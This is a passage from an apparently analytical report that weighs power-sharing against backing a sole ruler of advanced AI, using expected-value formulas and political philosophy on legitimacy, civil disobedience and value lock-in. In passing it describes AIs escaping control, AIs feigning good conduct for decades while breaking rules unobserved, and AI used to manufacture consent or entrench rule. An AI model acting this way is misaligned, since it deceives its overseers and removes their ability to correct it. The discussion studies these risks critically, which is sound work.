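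MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a world in which a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs would converge on the same moral view under good conditions. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future would then be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.1 × 0.00001, again one part in a million. Raising the 10 per cent figure by one part in a million adds 0.8 × 0.000001, which is almost as much. They think that someone who devoted their life to either task could add more than this without seeking power. If so, people should mostly act as though they live in the second world, because their best efforts achieve more there.

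They give a second reason, which they consider much more debatable. MacAskill expects he would care more about what happens on a cosmic scale if moral views converge. If views don't converge, he thinks his values after reflection would probably be closer to ordinary common sense, so less would be at stake.

The first reason relies on a generous estimate of what one person can do. If 10,000 people each raised the chance of survival by one in 100,000, together they would raise it by ten percentage points, but each additional person would probably contribute less than the last. The case for seeking power is also generous, since it assumes that the attempt at a hundredfold gain succeeds. Power partly means having more than other people, so people can't all multiply theirs by a hundred.

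The calculation doesn't cover people who could multiply their power enormously, for whom MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception. Those people have to go back to the break-even formula and consider how the other groups would respond.

### Could sharing power cause the fight?

The symmetry argument assumes that a peaceful division lasts. Many people who think about advanced AI doubt that it would, and some of them conclude that concentrated control is the less dangerous option. They cite stability, usually a reason to share power, as a reason not to share it.

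An AI that can design better AI and invent new weapons gives its owner power that may grow quickly and without warning, whereas a rifle gives a small, fixed amount. Past balances of power lasted because the parties knew roughly what the others could do and depended on one another for labour, taxes and soldiers. If such AI had many owners and any of them could suddenly leap ahead, each would have reason to strike first, and the most ruthless would have an advantage over the most patient.

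Having more owners can also raise the risk of catastrophe. In an invented example, each owner independently has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe through malice, panic or an AI that escapes control. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is then about 10 per cent with one owner, 63 per cent with ten and nearly 100 per cent with a hundred.

Good defences might help, but they would have to exist for every new kind of weapon before anyone used it. The threat of retaliation has so far deterred nuclear war, and it might work for a while here too. Deterrence would be harder to rely on once new weapons appeared every year and people had spread to other stars, and accidents would happen eventually.

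That leaves prevention, which would require someone to make sure that no owner was secretly building a weapon or a more capable AI. As factories and computers got smaller and spread underground, under the sea and into orbit, inspectors would have to watch more places more closely, and in the end they might need to watch everyone. Whoever ran such a system could use it to rule, so an attempt to share power would concentrate it instead. Giving one leading group a stronger AI to police the rest has the same weakness, because an AI that could stop every rival could also conquer them.

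This argument concerns AI that can transform itself or create enormously powerful weapons. People who accept it can, without contradiction, favour giving everyone access to weaker systems. Many of them would prefer that nobody built the dangerous kind until there was a better plan, and they regard concentrated control as the least bad option if someone is going to build it anyway.

If they are right about the danger, the woman has to lower S. Suppose a shared future has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing into a war worth minus 5, and is otherwise still worth 10. Its expected value falls to 4, and with F at minus 5, the break-even chance drops from 27 to about 16 per cent. But the weapons that make sharing dangerous would also be there during a contest for sole control, so she has to account for them in F too. If they lowered F to minus 20, the break-even chance would rise to 34 per cent,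 higher than it was before she considered the danger.

A quick victory might come before such weapons existed, and the damage might then be smaller. But the candidate for sole control would have to succeed while his rivals still had time to catch up, and if they noticed his attempt, they would have strong reason to hurry.

### Shared oversight and promises that hold

The instability argument supports the claim that somebody must control the most dangerous technology much more strongly than the claim that one person should, because a single inspection system can answer to many people. For example, encryption could divide control of the system among several parties. Its AI inspectors could be open for anyone to examine and reveal only whether a site is building weapons.

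Suppose ten countries oversee such a system, and using it for anything beyond its agreed purpose requires seven of them. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse it, the chance that at least seven are willing is about 1 in 110,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single overseer. The drawback is slower action. If stopping a weapon also requires seven votes, and each country has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, four or more will refuse about 1.3 per cent of the time. The countries could lower that risk by requiring fewer votes for an emergency inspection than for a permanent change in the rules. These estimates assume independence, but allies may abuse the system together, and a flaw in the AI inspectors could affect all ten countries at once. Nobody has built anything like this, so the estimates justify looking for a design but not yet feeling safe.

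The countries also need a reason to keep the agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when war destroys things, so some division of the spoils would leave both sides better off. Two of his answers are that states hide their strength and bluff about it, like the players in the compromise experiment, and that they can't trust each other's promises, especially when power is shifting.

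Suppose two equally strong blocs are competing for 100 points of value, and a war would destroy a fifth of it, so each can expect 40 points from fighting today. Next year one bloc will have a better AI and a 90 per cent chance of winning. The other could then expect only 8 points from a war, and would get just 28 even if the leading bloc gave it all 20 points saved by peace. The leading bloc would gladly promise it 45 points today in return for peace, but nothing would make the leading bloc keep that promise next year. The other bloc therefore does better by fighting now, even though neither is cruel or mistaken.

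The rich and the poor have the same problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of democracy. Extending the vote solves it because, as Goldstein and Salib explain, taking the vote away again requires either broad consent or a coup. Similarly, the leading bloc could give the other a share in the control of its AI while the two were still equal. That share would be worth more than a promise of 45 because the leader couldn't withdraw it alone.

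Goldstein and Salib expect institutions like these to become more valuable as war becomes more destructive. They are less convinced by AI systems that enforce a bargain permanently. Contracts, elections and laws already offer commitments of different strengths and lengths, and it isn't obvious to them why the parties would want the strongest and longest kind. Fearon's problem suggests one reason, which is that ordinary laws may be too weak when one side is about to pull far ahead. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a vote binds the rich only because a coup is difficult. AI could make a coup easier, so the weaker bloc would need real control over the system, not just a seat on its board.

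Slower progress would also help, because the promise fails when power shifts faster than institutions can adapt. *How to make the future better* lists slowing the rapid growth of AI capabilities as an option. If the leading bloc's chance of winning rose to 60 per cent next year instead of 90, the other bloc could still expect 32 points from a war. A peaceful division could then give it up to 52 points, which may be enough to make waiting worthwhile.

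In the woman's formula, a 40 per cent chance of collapse made the shared future worth 4 points, and her candidate needed a 34 per cent chance of winning. If better oversight and firmer promises cut the chance of collapse to 10 per cent, the shared future would be worth 8.5 points, and her candidate would need about a 41 per cent chance.

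## Deciding how much weight legitimacy deserves

If the woman's candidate had a better chance of winning than that, she should support him according to the formula. But the formula doesn't account for whether he would have any right to rule the people he defeated. Philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from, and therefore about how much value she should give up to respect it.

To separate legitimacy from risk, suppose he is certain to take power without bloodshed, and that by her values the future under him would be worth 100 and the shared future 90, 10 or 0.1. The only remaining objection to him is that other people would have no say. Choosing the shared future for that reason would give up 10, 90 or 99.9 per cent of the value.

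### Judging rulers by results

Instrumentalists think a way of governing is justified only by its results. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) treats every political system as a tool and asks which would work best. He imagines five strangers roped together on a steep mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the other two, who have never climbed, want an equal vote on the route. Arneson sides with the three, even when they force the others to follow.

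Arneson gives two answers to the objection that the beginners had a weak right to a say, which the danger outweighed. First, he says that government is also a high-stakes matter, so a weak right would be outweighed there too. Second, he lowers the stakes on the mountain to broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and still finds no right to vote. To answer the objection that emergencies are temporary, he imagines a mountain so tall that the five spend their whole lives climbing down.

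If Arneson is right, legitimacy adds nothing beyond the results a government produces, and the woman should refuse even a 10 per cent loss. Even so, this view gives her candidate no right to rule. Even if a few unselfish people knew every important political truth, giving everyone a vote might lead to better lives, for instance by making people more willing to cooperate. If it did, the experts would have no claim to power. Arneson also allows that there may be moral limits on how anyone sets up a government, so a person could accept his view and still condemn a coup.

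The woman's scores may also be the wrong ones to use. Arneson wants impartial principles to judge the results, and Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, wants a test that is impartial between different ideas of justice. Her neighbours could object that a 90 per cent loss by her values is no loss by theirs. This problem doesn't show up in the mountain example, because all five climbers want to get down. Arneson admits that nobody knows how to test whether people are good at recognising what is right rather than at getting what they want.

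Arneson considers handing power to a party with a particular idea of justice, such as one that protects every basic liberty except equal political rights. He calls the Bolsheviks' record with this strategy horrible. The political philosopher Jason Brennan, who also judges governments by their results, favours giving more power to knowledgeable citizens. Arneson notes that Brennan thinks a government without democracy could be liberal in principle, although democracies have protected freedom much better in practice.

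The legal philosopher Joseph Raz judges authority by its results for each person separately. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), someone normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following their instructions than by deciding for herself. For example, a patient usually does better by following a pharmacist's instructions than by working out the dose alone. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser might pass this test on a great many questions.

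But the reasons have to be the subject's own. If a farmer has reason to feed his family and look after his land, a ruler who uses the land to produce bliss in distant minds serves him only if everyone has a reason to maximise happiness, which the woman's neighbours dispute. Raz also thinks on some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself can be more important than deciding correctly. And if everyone could consult the same adviser, people would need a ruler only for decisions they have to make together.

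### Why being right may not be enough

David Estlund denies that knowing best gives anyone a right to rule. In his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains it, a procedure must make better decisions than random choice, and it must be the best of those that every reasonable citizen could accept. The woman's candidate fails the second condition even if he is right about everything, because reasonable people can doubt that he is.

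On Estlund's view, she should therefore accept a very large loss, provided the shared procedure beats a random one. A ruler picked by lottery was worth 0.1 to her, so a shared future worth 10 easily meets this condition and one worth 0.1 only ties. But this comparison uses her values, while Estlund's condition is about which decisions are actually better. His view also needs a way to decide who counts as reasonable. If reasonable people are those willing to set aside their controversial moral beliefs, she has to live in a society that ignores what she thinks matters most, which is an imposition on her too.

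The philosopher Peter Singer argues that when people disagree, giving everyone an equal say is a fair compromise. If each person insists on their own plan for everyone, each is in effect claiming to be dictator, and they can't all succeed. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends an equal say as a way of respecting each person's view. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people are biased about each other's interests, so they need to be able to see that society treats them as equals. Someone who overrides a vote because he knows better is treating the other voters as inferiors. On this view, a large loss by the woman's values gives her no special claim, because anyone who lost a vote could say the same.

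Under Thomas Christiano's argument, a majority can't use its equal say to take that say away from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view also implies that a democracy loses authority over a group that always loses votes, as has happened to some indigenous peoples, even if the majority means well. The woman's side is a thousandth of the population and might lose every vote forever. She could then demand control over some decisions, perhaps through the federal regions described earlier, but she still couldn't claim the right to make everyone else's decisions.

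Niko Kolodny objects to the relationship between ruler and ruled, however kind the ruler is. Whoever controls force usually decides who gets other kinds of power, so people can't be social equals if one of them alone controls force. Philip Pettit has a related worry about freedom. In an example Arneson uses against him, a troll under a bridge could stop people from crossing but never would. On Pettit's account, the travellers are still not free, because they can cross only as long as the troll chooses to let them.

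Arneson replies that a ruler could leave people more equal than a democracy does. A stable Protestant majority could follow every democratic procedure and still vote to subordinate Catholics, while a leader with no rivals could keep everyone else equal. In a society of 1,000, one leader above everyone else makes 999 unequal pairs of people. With two castes of 500, there are 250,000. But counting pairs ignores how unequal each pair is, and a secure ruler's power over each person would be close to total.

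Arneson also doesn't feel that distant legislators bully him, since he never meets them. A ruler whose AI could watch and speak to every person would be much less distant. Kolodny's objection might not apply to an AI that answered to nobody, because his ideal requires only that people have equal influence, and they would if none of them had any. The question would then be whether the AI itself stood above everyone.

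None of this shows how much value to give up for equality. In a thesis at Central European University, Kapelner argues that appeals to equality and autonomy can't justify a strong enough commitment to democracy. He instead defends democracy on the grounds that citizens who govern together help secure justice for each other. People wouldn't have that role under a single ruler, even a kind one who made just laws.

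### A good, a constraint or a reason for doubt

The woman could use these arguments in three ways, which lead to different choices.

She could weigh legitimacy against other goods. Suppose she thinks that having no say makes everyone's life a fifth less valuable. Her candidate's future is then worth 80 instead of 100, so she should prefer a shared future worth 90, but not one worth 10. To accept a 90 per cent loss for this reason, she would have to think that having no say removes more than nine-tenths of the value of people's lives, and few defenders of democracy claim that much. If only the people alive today had a complaint against the ruler, the deduction would be tiny compared with the value of billions of galaxies, and even a 10 per cent loss would be too much.

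If legitimacy is an absolute constraint, a person must not help a would-be sole ruler take power, however much worse the shared future would be. The constraint doesn't make the shared future better. She could consistently refuse to help him and still be glad if he won, just as someone might refuse to steal a painting and be pleased to see it in a museum.

Legitimacy could also give her a reason to doubt her judgement, since so many people would reject her plan. Suppose that if her values are mistaken, her candidate's future is worth nothing, but the shared future is worth 20, because some people in it have better values and can correct mistakes. If her values are right, the scores above apply. She should then choose her candidate only if she is sure enough that her values are right.

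| Loss from sharing | A good worth a fifth of the future | An absolute constraint | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Share | Share | Share unless she is over 67% sure |
| 90% | Choose the ruler | Share | Share unless she is over 18% sure |
| 99.9% | Choose the ruler | Share | Share unless she is over 17% sure |

Choosing a single ruler requires almost as much confidence in one's own values when a shared future would lose 99.9 per cent of the value as when it would lose 90 per cent. But someone who expects a loss that large usually thinks almost everyone else is wrong. If one person in 1,000 shares her values, and she gives each person's view the same chance of being right, she is only 0.1 per cent sure of her own. To choose the ruler, she would have to think her view about 170 times more likely to be right than the average one.

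How much disagreement should lower her confidence in her values depends on whether there is a moral truth. If there isn't, other people's votes are evidence of what they want, and she can go on wanting something else. She might still be mistaken about what she would want after reflection. If she has already lowered her scores to allow for that possibility, she shouldn't lower them again for the sake of legitimacy.

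### Can a constraint hold at cosmic stakes?

Most people who believe in moral constraints allow exceptions once enough is at stake, a view called *threshold deontology*. For example, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives, but not to save a million. Robert Nozick, whose political philosophy centers on individual rights, left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

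Any fixed threshold works badly if lives that nobody has created yet count toward it. Suppose the threshold is a million lives. One well-used galaxy could hold many more, so the constraint would restrain ordinary politicians but never anyone who planned to fill galaxies with people.

Making the threshold proportional to the wrong doesn't solve this. Suppose a takeover wrongs 8 billion people, while 20 billion galaxies could each hold a billion happy lives that would otherwise never exist. The takeover would create 2.5 billion lives for each person wronged. A threshold of a million to one is very demanding by ordinary standards, but this ratio is 2,500 times higher.

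Critics such as the legal philosopher Larry Alexander also find thresholds arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible to save 1,000 lives, then 999 people in danger have a reason to hope that one more person joins them. Thresholds for seizing power would have equally odd effects. A takeover that was wrong in 1900 might have become permissible in the 1920s, once astronomers realised how large the reachable universe is, though it would have wronged its victims just as much.

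A defender can answer that the threshold is about averting disasters, and that failing to create something wonderful is not the relevant kind of disaster. This fits many people's judgments. If the shared future is worth 0.1, the woman gains only 0.1 by preventing extinction and 99.9 by installing her candidate, yet many people would let her break a serious rule to prevent extinction but not to fill distant galaxies. Extinction would kill people who have a claim to go on living, whereas the minds she would like to create don't exist, so nobody is wronged if she doesn't create them.

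A total utilitarian might reject that distinction, because a new mind's happiness counts as much as anyone else's. The woman could agree with the utilitarian about what makes a future good and still think that existing people have a special claim not to be conquered. She can then keep the constraint even when she expects a 99.9 per cent loss, while allowing an exception for a catastrophe. But if she gives missed opportunities even a little weight in the threshold, the number of galaxies could again be enough to override the constraint.

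### Respecting other people's boundaries

Carlsmith makes a case for this kind of restraint in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is the nickname of an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A strict utilitarian with enough power might treat people the same way, because human bodies don't produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith thinks people should differ from Clippy in how they treat others as well as in what they want to make. For example, if someone doesn't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them.

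Carlsmith imagines a community of people who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend their money filling garages and warehouses with paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would stamp collectors or fans of unpleasant music. He then supposes that the paperclip lovers work so hard that they fairly come to own most of what exists, and that they will turn nearly all the resources of the future into paperclips. Everyone else stays safe in backyards he calls "extremely ample".

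Carlsmith considers this outcome a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from an attack and doesn't justify the same response. People may defend themselves against someone who tries to kill them or take what they own, and they may compete with the paperclip lovers for resources. But if they attacked the paperclip lovers to put the galaxies to better use, they would be the aggressors.

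Carlsmith gives no figure for how much value a person should be ready to lose, but his example comes close to the woman's 99.9 per cent. If she respected other people's boundaries, she could try to buy galaxies or persuade their owners, but she couldn't take them by force. But respecting boundaries wouldn't guarantee a shared future. Carlsmith notes that distant galaxies don't belong to us, and compares the competition for them to a race between countries to settle empty land. Someone might claim almost all of them without violating anybody's boundaries, and would then have much of a ruler's power over what the future contains.

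Critics of this position doubt that tolerance is safe. A group could behave well only until it was strong enough to do otherwise. A ruthless group can also keep a good reputation for as long as it is useful, while breaking the rules whenever nobody would find out. AIs might be able to keep up such a pretence for decades, which few humans can do. An AI that wanted allies could also copy itself instead of treating others well. Carlsmith specifies that the paperclip lovers will never turn on anyone, but in a real case nobody could be sure of that. The woman could reasonably insist on inspections and defences before she trusted such a group.

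The boundaries are also hard to define. A tall building takes away its neighbours' sunlight, and parents decide what their children eat and whether to vaccinate them. If an AI enforced boundaries strictly, people would have a reason to describe everything they disliked as a violation. Carlsmith agrees that the details are difficult and doesn't claim that liberalism is neutral.

Another objection is that sharing is hard to undo. If people kept control of the galaxies, they could reflect for a long time and give some away later, whereas they might never get back what they gave away at the start. But a small group of AI programmers could use the same argument to avoid sharing with the rest of humanity. Carlsmith warns that if different values are a good enough reason to exclude others, the programmers might end up giving power only to themselves.

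The paperclip example may also make tolerance seem to sacrifice more value than it does. Human paperclip enthusiasts would probably argue about styles, form friendships and admire great collectors, and their descendants might lose interest in paperclips. Much of what the woman values could survive in a society devoted to something she finds pointless. But Carlsmith concedes that a future could respect property and democratic laws and still contain no love, joy or even consciousness. To prevent that, people who care about these things need enough power of their own.

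### Who else is owed a say?

Many of the people affected by the choice belong to future generations and can't take part in it. If humanity eventually has a billion times as many members as it has today, present voters are one in a billion of the people whose lives they will shape. If they voted unanimously to fix the future permanently, they would have much the same power over later generations as a single ruler would. An arrangement that later generations can change treats them better, so respect for future people is a stronger reason to keep decisions open than to make one permanent decision together.

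Animals will never vote, but they may have a great deal at stake. Arguments from equal respect are about people who disagree, so they give little guidance about beings that can't take part in the disagreement. An instrumentalist can count animals' suffering among the results, which is one advantage of that view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for democracy based on self-government, in which a group has a right to make some bad decisions about its own affairs. Suppose the woman's 90-point loss consists of 85 points of happy minds that nobody creates and 5 points of cruelty to animals and digital minds. That right could protect neighbours who leave their galaxies empty, but not cruelty, because the victims didn't make the decision. She therefore has a much stronger case for intervening over the 5 points than over the 85. But a law against cruelty would be enough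 to deal with those 5 points, without a ruler who controls everything else.

Digital minds may be able to vote. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence do what present humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, so far as they would agree. If AIs that matter morally and are at least as intelligent as people already existed, Carlsmith thinks the proposal should plausibly include them too. Excluding them only because they aren't human would be prejudice, and rejecting them for having different values would rule out many humans as well.

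If 10 billion people shared power equally with 90 billion digital minds, people would hold a tenth of it. Those whose values the digital minds didn't share might then face the 90 per cent loss that the woman is considering. Limiting how fast AIs can copy themselves would slow the fall in people's share, but permanently limiting AIs' share of the vote would make them a minority that always loses. The woman cares about happiness in any kind of being, so giving happy digital minds a say might reduce her loss.

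### Whether people accept decisions they dislike

None of these theories implies that people will accept the procedure. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief in a system of authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this belief makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit does. If he was right, perceived legitimacy makes a shared future more likely to last, and the woman should include it in her estimate of stability.

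Some research suggests that fair procedures help people accept bad outcomes. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their view of the police and courts depended more on how fairly they thought the authorities had treated them than on whether they got the result they wanted. But most of their encounters with the authorities were everyday ones, and people who already trust the police may be quicker to call their treatment fair.

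An experiment by Sally Blount, published in 1995, varied how a split of $10 was chosen. Participants named the smallest share they would accept, knowing that they would get nothing if they refused an offer. On average, they wanted about $2.90 when the offer came from someone who would keep the rest, but only about $1.20 when chance determined it. Unlike these participants, a powerful group that dislikes its share of the galaxies might have an alternative to getting nothing, because it could try to take more.

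In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues published experiments on political decisions that found a weaker effect. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision had by far the strongest influence. People deciding the future of the galaxies would have much more to lose than the participants in any of these studies. The woman shouldn't assume that a fair vote alone would keep the losers from fighting.

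Acceptance is also poor evidence that a ruler has a right to rule because, as Herd noted, he could use a superintelligence to produce it. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. Even this test would fail if the ruler could choose those beliefs. The woman would learn more from what people said about him before his AI began to persuade them, or from whether they could still remove him if they changed their minds.

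## Testing the answer against how we treat imperfect governments today

The woman already lives under a government that does much less good, by her values, than it could, and she has never tried to overthrow it. Most people also think their country permits at least one serious wrong, but they still obey its laws, pay its taxes and campaign for change.

Suppose a man thinks factory farming is one of the worst things people have ever done. He votes for candidates who want to restrict it, and they usually lose. An army officer who shares his view then offers to seize power and close the farms. Few animal advocates would help the officer, even if they expected to lose the next two elections. If they are right to refuse, perhaps the woman should also refuse to support a ruler who agrees with her, and accept what she loses by sharing the future. But this follows only if the reasons for refusing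 today would still hold after the transition.

### How much people already tolerate

Forethought estimates that factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. People kill about 200 million chickens a day. If a typical farmed animal lives six weeks, as many chickens do, about 8 billion are alive at any moment, roughly one per person. How much this matters depends on how the man weighs their suffering. If an animal's life on a farm is a tenth as bad as an average human life is good, the farms cancel a tenth of the value of all human life today. If it is equally bad, they cancel all of it and the present world is worth about nothing by his values, though someone who believes this can still settle for voting.

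Foreign aid looks like a similar failure to anyone who thinks rich countries owe a great deal to poor ones. According to the OECD, the main donor countries gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income in 2024, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent. Several of the largest donors have cut their aid budgets since. Someone who thinks these countries should give 10 per cent would say they fall about 97 per cent short.

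Total utilitarians have a less familiar complaint, which is that the population is too small. Forethought points out that if American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late 19th century, the United States would now have over a billion people instead of about 340 million. If the additional people would have been as happy as the actual ones, the country has only about a third of the happiness it could have had. Yet few total utilitarians, if any, want a dictator who would enforce larger families.

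Forethought calls such examples disputable, and two of these conflict with each other. A billion Americans would probably eat about three times as much meat as Americans do now, so the total utilitarian's ideal country could be far worse than the real one by the man's values. No government can satisfy both, so at least one must accept a large loss.

However, the people who tolerate these losses are mostly not the ones who suffer them, just as voters who accept factory farming don't live in the cages. Past progress against slavery and discrimination came largely from the victims, who protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complained, even about servitude that was bad. Voters' tolerance of factory farming is therefore weak evidence that they are right to tolerate it.

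### Obeying laws one believes are unjust

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks why anyone should comply with an unjust law. His answer applies to societies that are nearly just, which he thinks have to be democracies. People in such a society have a duty to support its constitution, which has to rely on some form of majority rule. Majorities make mistakes, out of ignorance or self-interest. But no workable procedure would always decide in one person's favour, and agreeing on an imperfect one is better than having none. People therefore accept the risk of living under one another's mistakes. They have to comply with the majority's decision, but they don't have to think it is right.

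This duty has limits. Over time, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups, and it shouldn't be too heavy in any one case. Rawls doubts that the duty binds a minority that has suffered injustice for many years, and he thinks nobody has to accept the loss of basic liberties.

By this standard, most of the woman's loss doesn't excuse disobedience. If her neighbours fill their galaxies with monuments, they waste nearly everything she could have valued there, but they don't treat her unjustly. A ban on creating happy minds in her own galaxies might excuse disobedience, because her side would bear the whole burden and could never outvote the others.

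Between obeying and rebelling there is civil disobedience. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, defines this as openly breaking the law for reasons of conscience, without violence, usually to change a law or policy. People who do it accept the legal penalty, which helps to convince the majority that they are sincere. He gives three conditions that normally apply:

- The injustice is clear and serious, such as denying a minority the vote.
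- Ordinary appeals to the majority have failed.
- If many groups have equally strong complaints, they coordinate their protests, because the constitution might not survive if they all broke the law at once.

He would leave most disputes about taxes and economic policy to ordinary politics, because people can reasonably disagree about whether such policies are unjust and find it hard to set aside their own interests. So the person who wants more foreign aid should keep campaigning.

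The officer's coup would not be civil disobedience, because he would plan it in secret, use force and try to avoid punishment. Rawls accepts that militant resistance is sometimes justified, but for people who think their system is deeply unjust, not for those who accept its constitution and have lost a vote.

Civil disobedience also works only if the people it addresses can be persuaded. It appeals to the majority's sense of justice, and Rawls says it helps keep a constitution stable, as free elections and independent courts do. He notes that if people believe a king rules by divine right, they may plead with him but may not disobey. A secure ruler's subjects would be in much the same position whatever they believed, because he would not need to listen to them.

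Some critics think Rawls asks for too much obedience. In *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, the theologian John Courtney Murray holds that nobody is obliged to obey a law that is unjust in the proper sense, though the state may force people to comply. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt concludes that the duty to obey doesn't always outweigh the good that disobedience might do. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, defends a duty to obey that can cover unjust laws. He argues that obeying a law means doing what it requires because it requires it, so a duty to obey can't depend on first checking whether each law is just. But he agrees that other duties can outweigh this duty.

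### Could AI make institutions permanent?

The man can lose an election and try again, which makes losing easier to accept. But Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could make it possible to fix an institution's values for millions or even trillions of years.

Institutions have always changed, partly because their founders died and their successors wanted something else. Officials also misread or ignored instructions, subjects rebelled and enemies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AGI could deal with each of these. Computers could store a detailed record of what the founders wanted and correct any errors by comparing copies. AI systems that never aged could apply that record to new cases, perhaps by consulting digital copies of the founders, and loyal AI soldiers and police would not rebel.

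Protecting the record from accidents is much easier than making sure that nobody with access to every copy ever wants to change it. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places and replaces any lost copies once a year. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed by accident each year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, the total risk is still only about one in 100 million.

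An institution could also fall to an outside enemy, so the argument depends on the "dominant institution" mentioned earlier, which nobody can challenge. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to set one up. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in a liberal society would consent, and think the main question about lock-in is how such an institution could arise.

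Goldstein and Salib are right that the technology isn't enough to cause lock-in. But their reply applies to both of the woman's options, because a ruler with secure control of AI would be a dominant institution. If no dominant institution can arise, the single-ruler future isn't possible. If one can, its ruler could lock in his values, and he wouldn't need anyone's consent if he took power in a coup.

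A shared future could also become permanent without a dominant institution. Suppose a thousand groups each own a galaxy, nobody can conquer anyone else, and each group uses AI to keep its galaxy the way its founders wanted. Very little might change after that, although no group's mistake would affect more than a thousandth of the galaxies.

### Which reasons for tolerance would survive

People have several reasons to tolerate a government they think does wrong. The transition to transformative AI would strengthen some of these reasons and weaken others, and much depends on whether people could still change the shared future afterwards.

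| Reason for tolerance | If people can still change the shared future | If its values are locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can reverse mistakes | Stronger | Gone |
| Rulers depend on the ruled | Weaker | Weaker |
| People can leave | Stronger, if there is free space to settle | Depends on the locked-in rules |
| Rebellion is costly | Weaker for those with the best AI, probably stronger for others | Weaker for those with the best AI, probably stronger for others |
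| The loss is small or temporary | Weaker | Gone |
| One may be wrong | About the same | Stronger |

Goldstein and Salib take the first reason from the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Elections let voters remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and they give the losers a reason to accept the result, because the losers can expect another chance to win. Voters only need to notice when things are going badly, not know which policy is best.

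Even voters who are poor at judging governments can help. Suppose half of all possible governments are bad. At each election, voters have an 80 per cent chance of removing a bad government and a 40 per cent chance of removing a good one, and they pick the replacement at random. In the long run, the country has a bad government a third of the time, and each run of bad government lasts two and a half terms on average. A permanent ruler picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of being bad, and if he is, the country never gets rid of him.

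Goldstein and Salib expect this advantage to grow, partly because the future could go in many more directions than before, so the first policy people try is more likely to be wrong. But elections correct only what voters see as a mistake. Factory farming has survived because most voters won't remove a government over it, and the woman's neighbours would have even less reason to vote against monuments they enjoy. Elections would protect her from policies her neighbours came to regret, but those may account for only a small part of her loss.

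Unless people divided control of AI, it would make rulers less dependent on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This would be true whether or not anyone's values were permanent.

Someone who hates their government today can sometimes emigrate. Space settlement might give them many more places to go, including planets that govern themselves, but a ruler who owned every galaxy could leave them nowhere to go. Leaving would do little for the man or the woman, though, because he wants to help the animals that stay behind, and she would still lose the galaxies that other people owned. A group that wanted to be cruel could also leave, and there might be nobody near enough to stop it.

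Rebellions kill many people and often fail, which gives even angry citizens a reason to wait. Cheap weapons might give rulers more to fear from citizens, but Goldstein and Salib add that states may find it easier to detect plots. The few people who control the best AI would no longer need an army to seize power, so they would have less reason to hold back just when they had the most to gain. Once one of them was secure, rebellion might be hopeless, which would give everyone else a reason to submit to him but no reason to think he should be in charge.

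The man can also hope that his grandchildren will close the farms. The woman would have less hope of this kind in a shared future, even if people could still change it, because a galaxy built for one purpose may be hard to convert to another. If that future's values were locked in, her loss could last as long as the galaxies do.

The possibility of being wrong doesn't depend on technology in the same way. The man and the total utilitarian can't both be right about whether a country of a billion meat-eaters would be an improvement. AI advice might help them find out who is right, but if the decision is permanent, they have to make it before hearing most of that advice. A mistake would also be far worse. That gives the woman a stronger reason not to impose her values, and an equally strong reason to object if a majority tries to make its values permanent.

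### What permanence costs on each side

Permanence makes it worse to accept a bad shared outcome, but it can increase the harm of choosing the wrong ruler even more. Suppose the woman values the shared future at 10 as it stands. If people can keep changing it, she thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of improving to 50, so it is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 to her. If it is locked in, its value stays at 10.

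In this report's first example, the ruler she would actually get was worth 5.4, assuming he stayed forever. If people could remove him and go back to sharing power, even a terrible reign might be very short compared with the rest of history. In that case, the future would still be worth about 18, provided he did no lasting damage.

| | People can still change it | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared future | 18 | 10 |
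| Ruler she would actually get | about 18 | 5.4 |

Permanence costs her 8 points if the future is shared and about 12.6 if one person rules.

The chance of improvement also means she needs more confidence that a ruler shares her values. When the shared future was worth 10, the two options scored the same if the chance that he shared her values was a little over 11 per cent. When the shared future is worth 18, that chance has to be about 22 per cent.

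Someone certain of her own values might welcome permanence, because it would stop later voters from undoing her candidate's work. But every rival group that felt certain could reason the same way.

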